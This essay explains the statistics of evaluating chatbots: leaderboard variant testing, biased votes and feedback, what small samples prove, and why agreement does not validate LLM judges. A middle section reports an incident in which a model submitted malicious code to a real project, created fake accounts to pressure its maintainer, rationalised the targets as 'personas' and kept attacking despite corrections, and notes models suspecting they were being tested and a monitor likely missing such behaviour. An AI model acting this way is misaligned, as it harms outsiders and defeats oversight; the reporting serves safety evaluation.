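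*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before the company released Llama 4. Companies could test variants privately and withdraw them without publishing the scores. More than half of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

To show the effect on the live site, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different labels. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

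LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the 17-point gap between the two identical copies is ordinary noise, because their intervals overlap. This is true, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. But it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company benefits from noise if it can publish the higher of two scores.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replies that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ in quality, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives 14 points for the same case, or 11.5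 if 35% of the votes are ties that count as half a win, so LMArena's figure is plausible for variants of equal quality.

Real variants differ, so only part of the gain is luck. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is 11, the best of ten will appear about 35 points above average. About 27 of those points are a real advantage in winning votes and 8 are luck. Fresh votes remove only the luck. If a chosen variant's score is inflated by 17 points after its first 1,000 votes, another 3,000 votes shrink the inflation to about 4 points, and discarding the original 1,000 removes it at once.

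LMArena also said that its rules for pre-release tests had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. But from May 2025, if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the site marked the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. It also keeps a public list of retired models.

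Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a strict limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Under the 2026 policy, companies may still test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Readers of the leaderboard can't tell how many variants a company tested before publishing a score.

### What the votes reward

The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as saying it is good if testing helps models fit the preferences of millions of people. That is right only if the developer wants to measure those preferences.

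According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, an experimental version of Llama 4 came second on the leaderboard with long, engaging answers full of emojis. The version Meta released to the public was more concise, and users soon noticed the difference. The votes may have measured the experimental version's popularity accurately, but they provided little information about the model people could actually use.

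Developers with access to Arena's data can also use it to train a model to give answers that Arena's voters like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited, so a model can improve a lot on prompts of this kind without becoming much better in general. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses an LLM judge, so the model might not gain as much with human voters.

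Arena's style-controlled leaderboards correct for some influences of style. They add terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for features of an answer, such as its length, and estimate how much each feature affects votes. The remaining score is meant to describe the model with style held constant. This works for features that software can count, but an answer's agreement with the user is harder to measure. The right adjustment is also debatable when a longer answer really is more useful. In July 2026, the site began to rank models by factual accuracy as well as preference, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*.

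### Whose votes they are

Arena's voters are volunteers who were not selected to represent the population. Suppose that people under 35 cast 60% of the votes but make up 30% of the intended users, and that a model wins 60% of the younger people's votes and 45% of everyone else's. Its raw win rate is 54%, but weighting the votes to match the intended users' ages lowers it to 49.5%. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise because each older person's vote counts for more, so 1,000 weighted votes give only about as much precision as 730 unweighted ones.

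Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used this kind of weighting in HUMAINE, a study reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants and so has an interest in showing that representative samples matter. They paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, balanced across 22 groups by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, to talk with two unnamed models at once. Participants chose the topic of each conversation, which had at least three turns, then compared the models on four qualities and named an overall winner. The researchers used a version of the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how each group's preferences differed from the average, and weighted the groups to match census data.

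Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first out of 28 models in HUMAINE, with a 95.6% probability of being the best, and it also leads the Arena-Rank example. The two rankings agree less below first place. DeepSeek's V3 model from March 2025 came second in HUMAINE, ahead of xAI's Grok 4, but it isn't among the top ten in the Arena-Rank example, where Grok 4 is third. The different voters may be one reason, but the conversations and the set of competing models also differed.

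Age divided the participants most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Chance inevitably shifts some ranks when many models are nearly tied, but the groups were of similar size, so it should have affected all three figures about equally. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

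The study also shows that votes are a poor way to measure some qualities. Only 10% of the verdicts on the overall winner were ties, but 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety were. To detect a 55% win rate among decisive votes, a developer would need about 870 comparisons for the overall winner and 2,200 for trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues think that ordinary conversations rarely test a model's safety, and they recommend scenarios designed to do so. That seems a better use of money than collecting the extra votes.

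Weighting by age or ethnicity can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, and a single average can hide a divided public even when the sample is perfect. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In another, ten equal groups have ten different rankings, but everybody's favourite is a, b or c. Every pair of models has the same win rate in both populations, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks a, b and c at the top for both. But 40% of people in the first population prefer d, e and f to all three of those models.

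Single votes from separate people cannot distinguish these two cases, however many there are. The developer has to record who is voting or collect several comparisons from each person, so repeat voters are useful here. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) takes the first approach and finds that different groups of Arena voters often prefer opposite models in the same pairing. Such reversals are convincing only when the groups are large. In the HUMAINE data that the paper also uses, the smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes on 15 models, or about 13 per pair. With so few votes per pair, many reversals will be due to chance.

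### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Inside a product, few users vote. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant at Google for nine weeks. Out of roughly 36,000 turns, about 200 (0.6%) received a thumbs up or down. The study also used a language model to look for praise or frustration in the developers' next messages. The model found some in about 8% of turns, mostly negative. People who checked a sample of these labels agreed with 75% of them.

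A response rate this low matters more because the people who click are not a random sample, and small changes in who clicks can look like changes in quality. Suppose 90% of an assistant's replies satisfy the user, and that satisfied users rate 0.5% of replies while dissatisfied ones rate 1%. The share of thumbs up is then 82%. If a new version is equally good but warmer, and this leads satisfied users to rate 0.75% of replies while dissatisfied users still rate 1%, the share rises to 87%. With a million replies per version, this gap is about eight standard errors, even though quality has not changed.

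Thumbs ratings also miss some of the worst failures. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs for unhelpful answers, but some at first looked for another way to report a potentially harmful answer because they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. A developer who counts only thumbs-down ratings could therefore miss dangerous answers while recording mildly irrelevant ones.

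Users sometimes approve of harmful answers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a belief that they were being persecuted or scripting their every message to a romantic partner. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in Claude's feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs up more often than the baseline.

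Feedback came only from users who chose to submit it, so this result may not hold for all users. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an assistant. Still, a few users later told Claude that they regretted sending messages it had drafted. A rating given when the draft appeared would have come too early to capture this regret.

### What an A/B test can fix

An A/B test divides users at random, so the two groups have similar habits and needs on average. The company can then fairly compare any measure that exists for every assigned user, such as thumbs-down clicks per person, counting those who never click as zero. Comparing the share of thumbs up among clicks may be unfair, because the new version can affect who chooses to click. The misleading rise from 82% to 87% could therefore occur even in a properly randomised test.

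Because users rate few replies, these tests also need many more replies than ratings. Detecting a rise in the share of thumbs up from 80% to 82% takes about 6,000 ratings per version. If users rate 0.6% of replies, each version needs about a million replies. Replies to the same person also aren't independent. The developers in the Google study averaged 97 turns each. If the correlation between one person's turns were 0.05, all 36,000 turns would be equivalent to only about 6,200 independent ones, so the analysis should treat the user, not the reply, as the unit.

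Some products instead show a user two answers and ask for a choice. The company then has to randomise which models appear and on which side. In March 2026, Arena began asking for choices like this in 10% of its ordinary chats. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry model. Random placement cancels the left-side bias on average, since each model appears on the left half of the time, but it doesn't cancel the same-company bias, which helps companies whose models people had already been using.

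Return visits avoid non-response because the company can observe them for every user, but they are a weak measure of satisfaction. In the Google study, the correlation between the tone of developers' messages and whether they returned within the next four weeks was only 0.15. Return visits can also reward the wrong behaviour, as they reportedly did for the sycophantic GPT-4o. A better option is to survey a few thousand randomly chosen users from each group and remind those who don't answer. The survey should ask a specific question, such as whether the assistant told them something they needed to hear. Asking again a week later would pick up some of the regret that an immediate rating misses.

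## What expert reading can establish from small samples

After reading a few dozen conversations, an experienced tester can often describe a fault that would be hard to identify from a thumbs-down rating. How much those conversations prove depends on the claim, because different claims need different evidence. For example, a tester who reports that a model flatters people may mean that flattery occurs, that some habit of the model's amounts to flattery, or that flattery is common.

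### Existence, kind and frequency

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI deliberately gave it access to the real internet. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

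The transcript of a single run, the record of what the model did, can prove that a behaviour exists. This doesn't require a significance test, because one clear case refutes the claim that the model never behaves that way. A case is clear if the record is complete, a second reader agrees about what happened and the tester didn't tell the model to do it.

The kind of behaviour was less clear from the transcript. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It might have made an honest mistake, or it might have reasoned towards whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. The single transcript was consistent with both explanations, so AISI had to run experiments to tell them apart.

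Estimating how often a behaviour occurs requires counting the runs in which it appears. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or 21% (95% Wilson interval 11% to 35%). If the most severe case is counted as one run in 43, the interval for its rate is 0.4% to 12%.

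### The chance of seeing a behaviour at all

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in n randomly chosen ones is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A random sample of 20 conversations has an 88% chance of including at least one with a behaviour that occurs in 10% of all conversations, but only an 18% chance if the behaviour occurs in 1%.

| True frequency | Seen in 20 | Seen in 100 | Seen in 300 | Conversations for a 95% chance |
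|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

A tester who reads 20 or 30 conversations will probably see every common fault, which is why short "vibe checks" are useful before a release. These checks are unreliable for faults that affect one conversation in a hundred, even though a chatbot with millions of users will produce many of them.

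Experts also learn little about how often a behaviour occurs from seeing it once. If one conversation out of 20 contains flattery, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 24%.

### When nothing turns up

Suppose a tester reads n random conversations and sees no flattery. The highest plausible rate of flattery, p, is the rate at which the tester would still have a 5% chance of seeing none. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The highest plausible rate is about 14% after 20 clean conversations (the approximation gives 15%), 3% after 100, and 1% after 300.

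Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule in a medical journal in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons, some of whom claimed zero mortality after a series of operations without a death. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a tool for estimating how many records in a collection match a criterion. When a sample contains no matches, the tool uses 10% instead of the usual 5%, which gives an upper bound of 2.3/n, but it never reports an upper bound below 1%.

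The rule assumes that the reader notices every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. If the reader notices only a fraction d of cases, the bound becomes 3/(nd). A reader who misses half of all flattering replies and finds none in 300 conversations can therefore rule out only rates above 2%, instead of rates above 1%.

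Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety tests. If a model answers none of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a published test set, harmfully, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. Kaur also compares the evidence for two possible harm rates, 0.1% and 0.05%. A run of 520 harmless replies favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, while one harmful reply among the 520 favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5.

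When the rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, the same single harmful reply favours the lower rate by a factor of almost seven, because the higher rate would produce about five harmful replies in 520. One observation can therefore prove that a behaviour exists and also be evidence that it is rarer than people feared.

Experts cannot read enough random conversations to assess very rare behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers harmful outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion attempts. By the rule of three, ruling out such rates would take between 300,000 and 3 billion samples with no harmful output.

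Skilled testers, though, search for faults rather than sampling at random, so their failure to find one can be informative. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing procedure finds harm in 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is bad fall by a factor of nine. If bad models gave harmful replies to 0.1% of a fixed set of prompts and acceptable models to 0.05%, a developer would need about 4,400 replies, all harmless, to get the same evidence. But if the procedure finds harm in 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, finding nothing lowers the odds only by a factor of 1.5.

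A company can learn these rates by giving testers some models with known faults and some without, and recording what the testers report. OpenAI hasn't published them for its GPT-4o testers.

### Saturation

Researchers who conduct interviews decide they have enough when further interviews add nothing new, a point they call saturation. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) traces the idea to the sociologists Glaser and Strauss, who introduced it in 1967 for building theories from qualitative data.

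Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) carried out the best-known test of how soon interviews reach saturation. They analysed 60 interviews and found no need to go beyond the twelfth. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, a review of health research, adds that the 2006 study had fairly similar interviewees and narrow questions. It cites another study, across several sites and cultures, in which it took 20 to 40 interviews to find the themes common to all the sites.

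The twelve-interview result mostly concerns common themes. *The mechanisms linking work-life balance and well-being among Chinese college teachers* cites it to justify a small sample, and reports that 94% of the high-frequency themes had appeared within six interviews and 97% within twelve. The formula for sightings similarly gives a theme that 30% of people mention a 99% chance of appearing in twelve interviews, but a theme that 5% mention only a 46% chance.

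The teacher study stopped after 13 interviews because the last three had produced nothing new. This matches a rule in the health review, which is to analyse an initial batch of interviews, for example ten, and then stop after three more without a new idea. The rule gives only a weak guarantee that no theme has been missed, because a theme that 10% of teachers would mention has a 25% chance of being absent from all 13 interviews.

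For a random sample, an estimate devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good is more informative. It divides the number of kinds of fault seen exactly once by the number of conversations read, which gives roughly the number of new kinds to expect in the next conversation. If 100 conversations have revealed twelve kinds of fault, four of them seen only once, about one further conversation in 25 will add another kind.

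Saturation helps a tester decide whether a list of faults is nearly complete, but even a complete list doesn't show whether a difference in frequency is statistically significant. A tester could read twelve conversations with each version of a chatbot and find the same faults in both, but flattery might occur in six conversations with the new version and three with the old. Two equally flattering versions would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time.

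### From notes to a count

To measure a fault, a developer has to turn the tester's impressions into a category that other people can apply. *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar based on their courses for engineers and product managers, recommends starting with a domain expert who reads transcripts and writes free-form notes about anything that seems wrong from the user's point of view. The expert usually starts with the first failure in each transcript and leaves the causes for later. The expert then groups similar notes into categories and counts the notes in each.

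Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 30 transcripts by hand, then continuing to about 100, or further if new kinds of failure keep appearing. They advise against writing detailed scoring criteria beforehand, because reviewers checking a list can overlook problems that aren't on it. People's idea of a good answer also changes as they read, which Husain and Shankar call "criteria drift". In their example, a support agent follows company policy by passing refund requests to a human, and the reviewer realises how much this frustrates customers only after reading several conversations.

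The counts from this stage help a team choose what to fix, but they don't show how often each fault occurs in ordinary use. Husain and Shankar have a software agent pick a diverse set of transcripts, which overrepresents unusual ones. Suppose the agent takes ten conversations from each of ten topics, and a fault occurs in five of the ten about poetry and nowhere else. The fault appears in 5% of the sample, but if poetry accounts for 1% of real conversations, the fault's true rate is closer to 0.5%.

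Counting a behaviour in the conversations that first drew attention to it overestimates its rate, even when the sample is random. A behaviour that occurs in 2% of conversations has a 33% chance of appearing in a sample of 20. Testers create a category for it only if it appears, and then it makes up at least 5% of the sample and 6% on average, three times its true rate. In general, the average rate among samples that contain a behaviour is its true rate divided by the chance of seeing it at all. A further problem is that a tester who has just written a definition to fit certain conversations will find that it fits them.

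Fresh conversations solve both problems. For the flattery test, the developer might define unearned praise as "calling the user's work good without mentioning a serious flaw that a competent reader would notice", and add a few borderline examples. Two raters then apply this definition to new, randomly chosen conversations without knowing which version produced them or what the other rater decided. If they often disagree, the developer should revise the definition on a practice set before drawing the final sample. Anthropic applies a similar standard to test items for AI agents, which should be clear enough for two experts to reach the same verdict independently.

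Suppose the raters find unearned praise in 24 of 300 conversations with the new version and 9 of 300 with the old. The rates are 8% and 3%, and the 95% interval for the difference is 1.4 to 8.6 percentage points. It took 1,200 ratings to turn the tester's original impression into this measurement.

### Replaying one episode

AISI's follow-up to the Mythos 5 incident shows how much researchers can learn from a single transcript. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the moment just before the model submitted its malicious code. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary and let the model continue, while a simulator with no internet access generated the responses from websites and tools.

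The researchers first removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary, then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They ran each of nine versions of the summary 25 times, for a total of 225 runs per model. If Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken about the maintainer, the clarifications should have stopped it. With all 16 included, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Because it never stopped in those runs, the rule of three puts the true rate of continuing at 88% or more.

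When the researchers asked the model directly, after only about four clarifications it stated more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, so an honest mistake is a poor explanation for the attacks. In a further test, they added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The interval for that rate is 4% to 30%, but three cases are enough to show that the instruction doesn't reliably prevent attacks.

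These rates apply only from the point where the replay began. The model was already about to attack, so 25 out of 25 doesn't measure how often it would attack in a new test. "Continuing" also included preparing an attack without carrying it out.

The researchers also listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification they had seen when asking models whether the maintainer was real, then had another Claude model, Opus 5, mark which types appeared in each answer. The most common, at 90%, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, which many human programmers also have. Every type supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion depends on what would let the model finish its task.

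Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model the researchers tested. This comparison needs some caution, because 14 of the 15 types of invalid justification occurred in Mythos 5's answers. If the researchers compiled the list of types mainly from those answers, it would cover Mythos 5's invalid justifications better than other models'. Counting the types in the same answers used to compile the list could also inflate the frequency of the rarest types, but it would hardly affect a type that appears in 90% of the answers.

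To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers then created 100 new simulated scenarios and ran each one several times:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

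If the runs were independent, the upper bounds would be 1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5. But the runs are grouped by scenario, with three per scenario for Opus 5.5 and five for GPT-5.5, so both bounds could be as high as 3%, the figure for 100 independent runs.

The two zeros also have different explanations. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might attack if an attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking was harmful or out of scope. But the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement this explains. Only reading the reasoning revealed this problem, and more runs of the same scenarios wouldn't help resolve it.

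The 60% rate at which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders applies only to this set of scenarios. Every scenario began with a summary of failed attempts, which makes an unusual route more tempting, so 60% is not the rate to expect in ordinary hacking tests. The figure is useful mainly for comparing models.

### Expectation, blinding and unusual prompts

Testers usually know which version is new, and often what their colleagues are worried about. After a public scandal over flattery, they will notice flattering phrases that they would have ignored a month earlier. To prevent this, the developer should hide which version produced each conversation, mix conversations from both versions in random order and have testers write notes before discussing them. Style can still give a version away, so the developer should also ask testers to guess which version they are reading. If they are right much more than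 half the time, the blinding has failed.

Blind comparison can also test whether a vague unease is more than chance. Ten testers could each talk to both versions of a model, labelled only X and Y, and name the one that feels worse. If the versions were equally good, nine or more testers would choose the same one only about 2% of the time. Eight or more would do so about 11% of the time, too often to rule out chance. Even a unanimous result would only be a reason to investigate further, as the GPT-4o testers' unease was.

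Testers' prompts can show that a fault exists even if they aren't typical of real use, provided that real users might plausibly write something similar. Provocative prompts are the quickest way to find a fault, but they can't show how often it occurs in real use. To estimate that, the developer should look for the fault in a random sample of real conversations, with the users' privacy protected.

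### Models as readers

Experts can't read millions of transcripts, so developers use language models to screen them. Husain and Shankar let an agent search for further examples only after the expert has annotated 30 transcripts alone, because early suggestions can bias the expert's judgement. The expert accepts or rejects each suggestion, which catches false alarms but not the cases the agent overlooks.

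Missed cases are the harder problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts from Anthropic's own tests found three incidents like AISI's. The search had left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

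Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the scan misses little. A scan that catches only half of such cases would find all four about 6% of the time. Reading a small random sample of the unflagged transcripts couldn't rule out many missed incidents either. If people read 300 and found none, the 95% upper limit from the rule of three would be about 1%, or 4.7 million of the 472 million unflagged transcripts.

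Planting known cases is a more practical check. If the developer hides 60 transcripts of real or staged incidents among the others and the model flags them all, it probably misses no more than 5% of cases like those. The planted cases should include some in which the reasoning of the model in the transcript makes a harmful action look harmless. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the earlier incidents for that reason.

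## Why agreement with human raters does not validate an automatic judge

A language model that screens transcripts only has to find cases for people to check, but developers often want an LLM judge to replace human ratings altogether. Kim (2026) describes the usual justification for this in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. Researchers have experts rate a convenient sample of answers and compare these ratings with the judge's. If the two agree well enough, the researchers rely on the judge alone from then on.

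The argument has had good evidence behind it since LLM judges became popular. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time in the early study *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). More recently, *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) called its judge "human-aligned" because of a correlation of 0.82 on 250 answers. The four human reviewers in that study rated how appropriate the judge's marks were, and seeing those marks before giving their own opinions may have raised the correlation.

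### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a rater and a judge each mark the same 100 replies as good or bad:

| | Judge: good | Judge: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: good | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Rater: bad | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of replies on which the two marks match, here 76 + 12 = 88%. A judge that called every reply good without reading any of them would still reach 80%.

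Cohen's kappa corrects for such agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two marked replies independently, each keeping their own share of "good" marks. In the example, p_e = 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.704, so κ = 0.176/0.296 = 0.59. The judge that calls everything good gets a κ of 0. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and higher ones as "almost perfect".

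The correlation in this table is 0.60. Correlation measures how closely the two sets of marks rise and fall together, so on a five-point scale it can hide a constant offset. A judge that scores every answer one point higher than the raters do has a correlation of 1 with them but never gives the same mark. For such scales, researchers therefore often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

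How closely a judge appears to agree with human raters depends heavily on the measure used. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human experts on MT-Bench. Percent agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. The correction explains less than half of the drop, since 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest is probably because the percentages leave out comparisons that the experts called ties, while kappa seems to include them.

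### How a judge with 93% agreement can reverse a result

Researchers usually compute all three measures on a single pool of items, so the results don't show whether the judge errs differently for one model than for another. A comparison of two models depends on that difference.

Suppose the new version of a chatbot writes longer replies than the old one, and the judge likes long replies. It forgives some bad long replies and rejects some good short ones. The numbers are invented:

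| | Old version (short) | New version (long) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Good, according to people | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| Good replies the judge marks bad | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Bad replies the judge marks good | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Good, according to the judge | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| Agreement | 94% | 92% | 93% |

Human raters favour the old version by 4 points, while the judge favours the new one by 6. The usual checks don't reveal this reversal: the pooled kappa is 0.76, and the judge's overall share of good replies is within a point of the human share. Computing agreement separately for each version doesn't reveal it either, since the results are 94% and 92%. The judge's errors tend to lower the old version's score and raise the new one's, but agreement measures only how often the judge errs, not in which direction.

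If b is the judge's average mark minus the human average for a given version, then

judge's gap = true gap + (b_new − b_old)

Here b_new is +6 points and b_old is −4, which turns a true gap of −4 into +6. When replies are marked good or bad and each version has the same number of replies, the distortion can be as large as twice the overall disagreement rate, or 14 points at 93% agreement. Agreement would have to exceed 98.5% to guarantee, on its own, that a 3-point gap has the right sign.

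A developer could look for the problem by comparing b for the two versions, but validation samples are often too small for this. With 30 human-rated replies per version, the standard error of b_new − b_old in this example is about 7 points, so a significance test would miss the 10-point distortion about two-thirds of the time. Kim objects to the usual argument partly because researchers rarely justify the size of their validation samples.

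Errors that affect both models equally do much less damage. *Judging the Judges* (2024) assumes that a judge gives the correct verdict with probability P_c and otherwise accepts the answer with probability P₊, its leniency. For a judge built on Llama 2, an old model, these were 0.66 and 0.99, so it accepted almost everything it couldn't assess. Under these assumptions, a true gap of 6 points would shrink to about 4, making it harder to detect but not reversing it. Randomising the order of the answers cancels a judge's preference for the first one, as it does with human voters.

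A judge's preference for answers from its own model family may now be a better example than length of a bias that differs by model. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length (below 0.011 for every judge), though they tested only one set of scoring instructions. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) describes an analysis of twelve judges, most of which favoured their own answers and those of other models in their family. This is a problem for a company that uses one of its models to judge the others.

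Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. In the same analysis, the judges agreed with each other far more often than with the human voter. Even when all twelve judges chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement must be noise in the human votes, since two people often disagree as well. But *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* also found that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence from more than 350 models that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them.

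### Why more judge scores make this worse

Judge scores are cheap, so a developer who is unsure of a result will be tempted to collect more of them. As with votes won through flattery, this only narrows the interval around the wrong answer. For the two chatbot versions above, the judge's marks give:

| Replies per version | Judge's 95% interval for the new version's lead |
|---|---|
| 100 | −4.4 to +16.4 points |
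| 1,000 | +2.7 to +9.3 |
| 10,000 | +5.0 to +7.0 |

The true value, −4, lies just inside the first interval and far outside the others.

The false-positive rate rises with the number of replies for the same reason. If two versions are equally good but the judge's bias favours one by 3 points, the difference in the judge's marks will be statistically significant about 8% of the time with 100 replies per version, 40% with 1,000 and almost always with 10,000.

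Arawjo measured this effect in simulations where human ratings had no true difference between groups. The simulated judge added random noise and, in many scenarios, a bias that differed between groups. Arawjo then ran standard significance tests on the judge's scores and measured their false-positive rate, which should be 5%.

On five-point ratings, the false-positive rate was highest when the weighted kappa was about 0.80 to 0.90, which most researchers would consider excellent agreement. It returned to 5% only when kappa was above 0.99. On continuous scores, the rate rose steadily with the correlation between judge and human. On binary marks, a higher kappa meant fewer false positives, as one would expect, but a kappa of 0.81 still gave a rate of about 37%.

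A biased judge can be more misleading when it agrees more closely with human raters, because the random noise that lowers agreement also hides the bias. Suppose a judge's bias favours one model by 0.3 standard deviations of the human ratings, and each model has 200 answers. If the judge's scores correlate at 0.94 with human ratings within each model, a test will report a false difference about 81% of the time. A much noisier judge with the same bias and a correlation of 0.45 will lead to a false difference only 27% of the time.

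High agreement doesn't cause false positives by itself, though. When Arawjo simulated judges with noise but no bias, the false positive rate stayed at 5%. Developers can raise agreement by removing bias, which makes false positives less likely, or by removing noise, which makes any remaining bias easier to mistake for a finding.

How often this happens in practice depends on how biased real judges are, which we can't learn from simulations. The false-positive rate for numeric scores, averaged over the main set of scenarios, was about 15–17%, depending on the test. On four collections of real judge scores it was between 57% and 97%, but Arawjo deliberately made those tests harsh by using a different judge for each group. The results reflect differences in strictness between judges more than how a single judge treats two models.

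### A spurious finding on real essays

Arawjo's most convincing example uses a single panel of judges and 860 real essays by US students learning English. The essays cover four topics, which stand in for the models being compared. Two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5. The average human scores for the topics ranged from 3.06 to 3.15, with no significant difference (p = 0.47).

Six judges from six companies scored every essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores. The judges had seen example essays from other topics, with expert scores. To imitate a careful validation, Arawjo compared the averages with the human scores on 30 randomly chosen essays per topic. The weighted kappa was 0.66, or "substantial" agreement.

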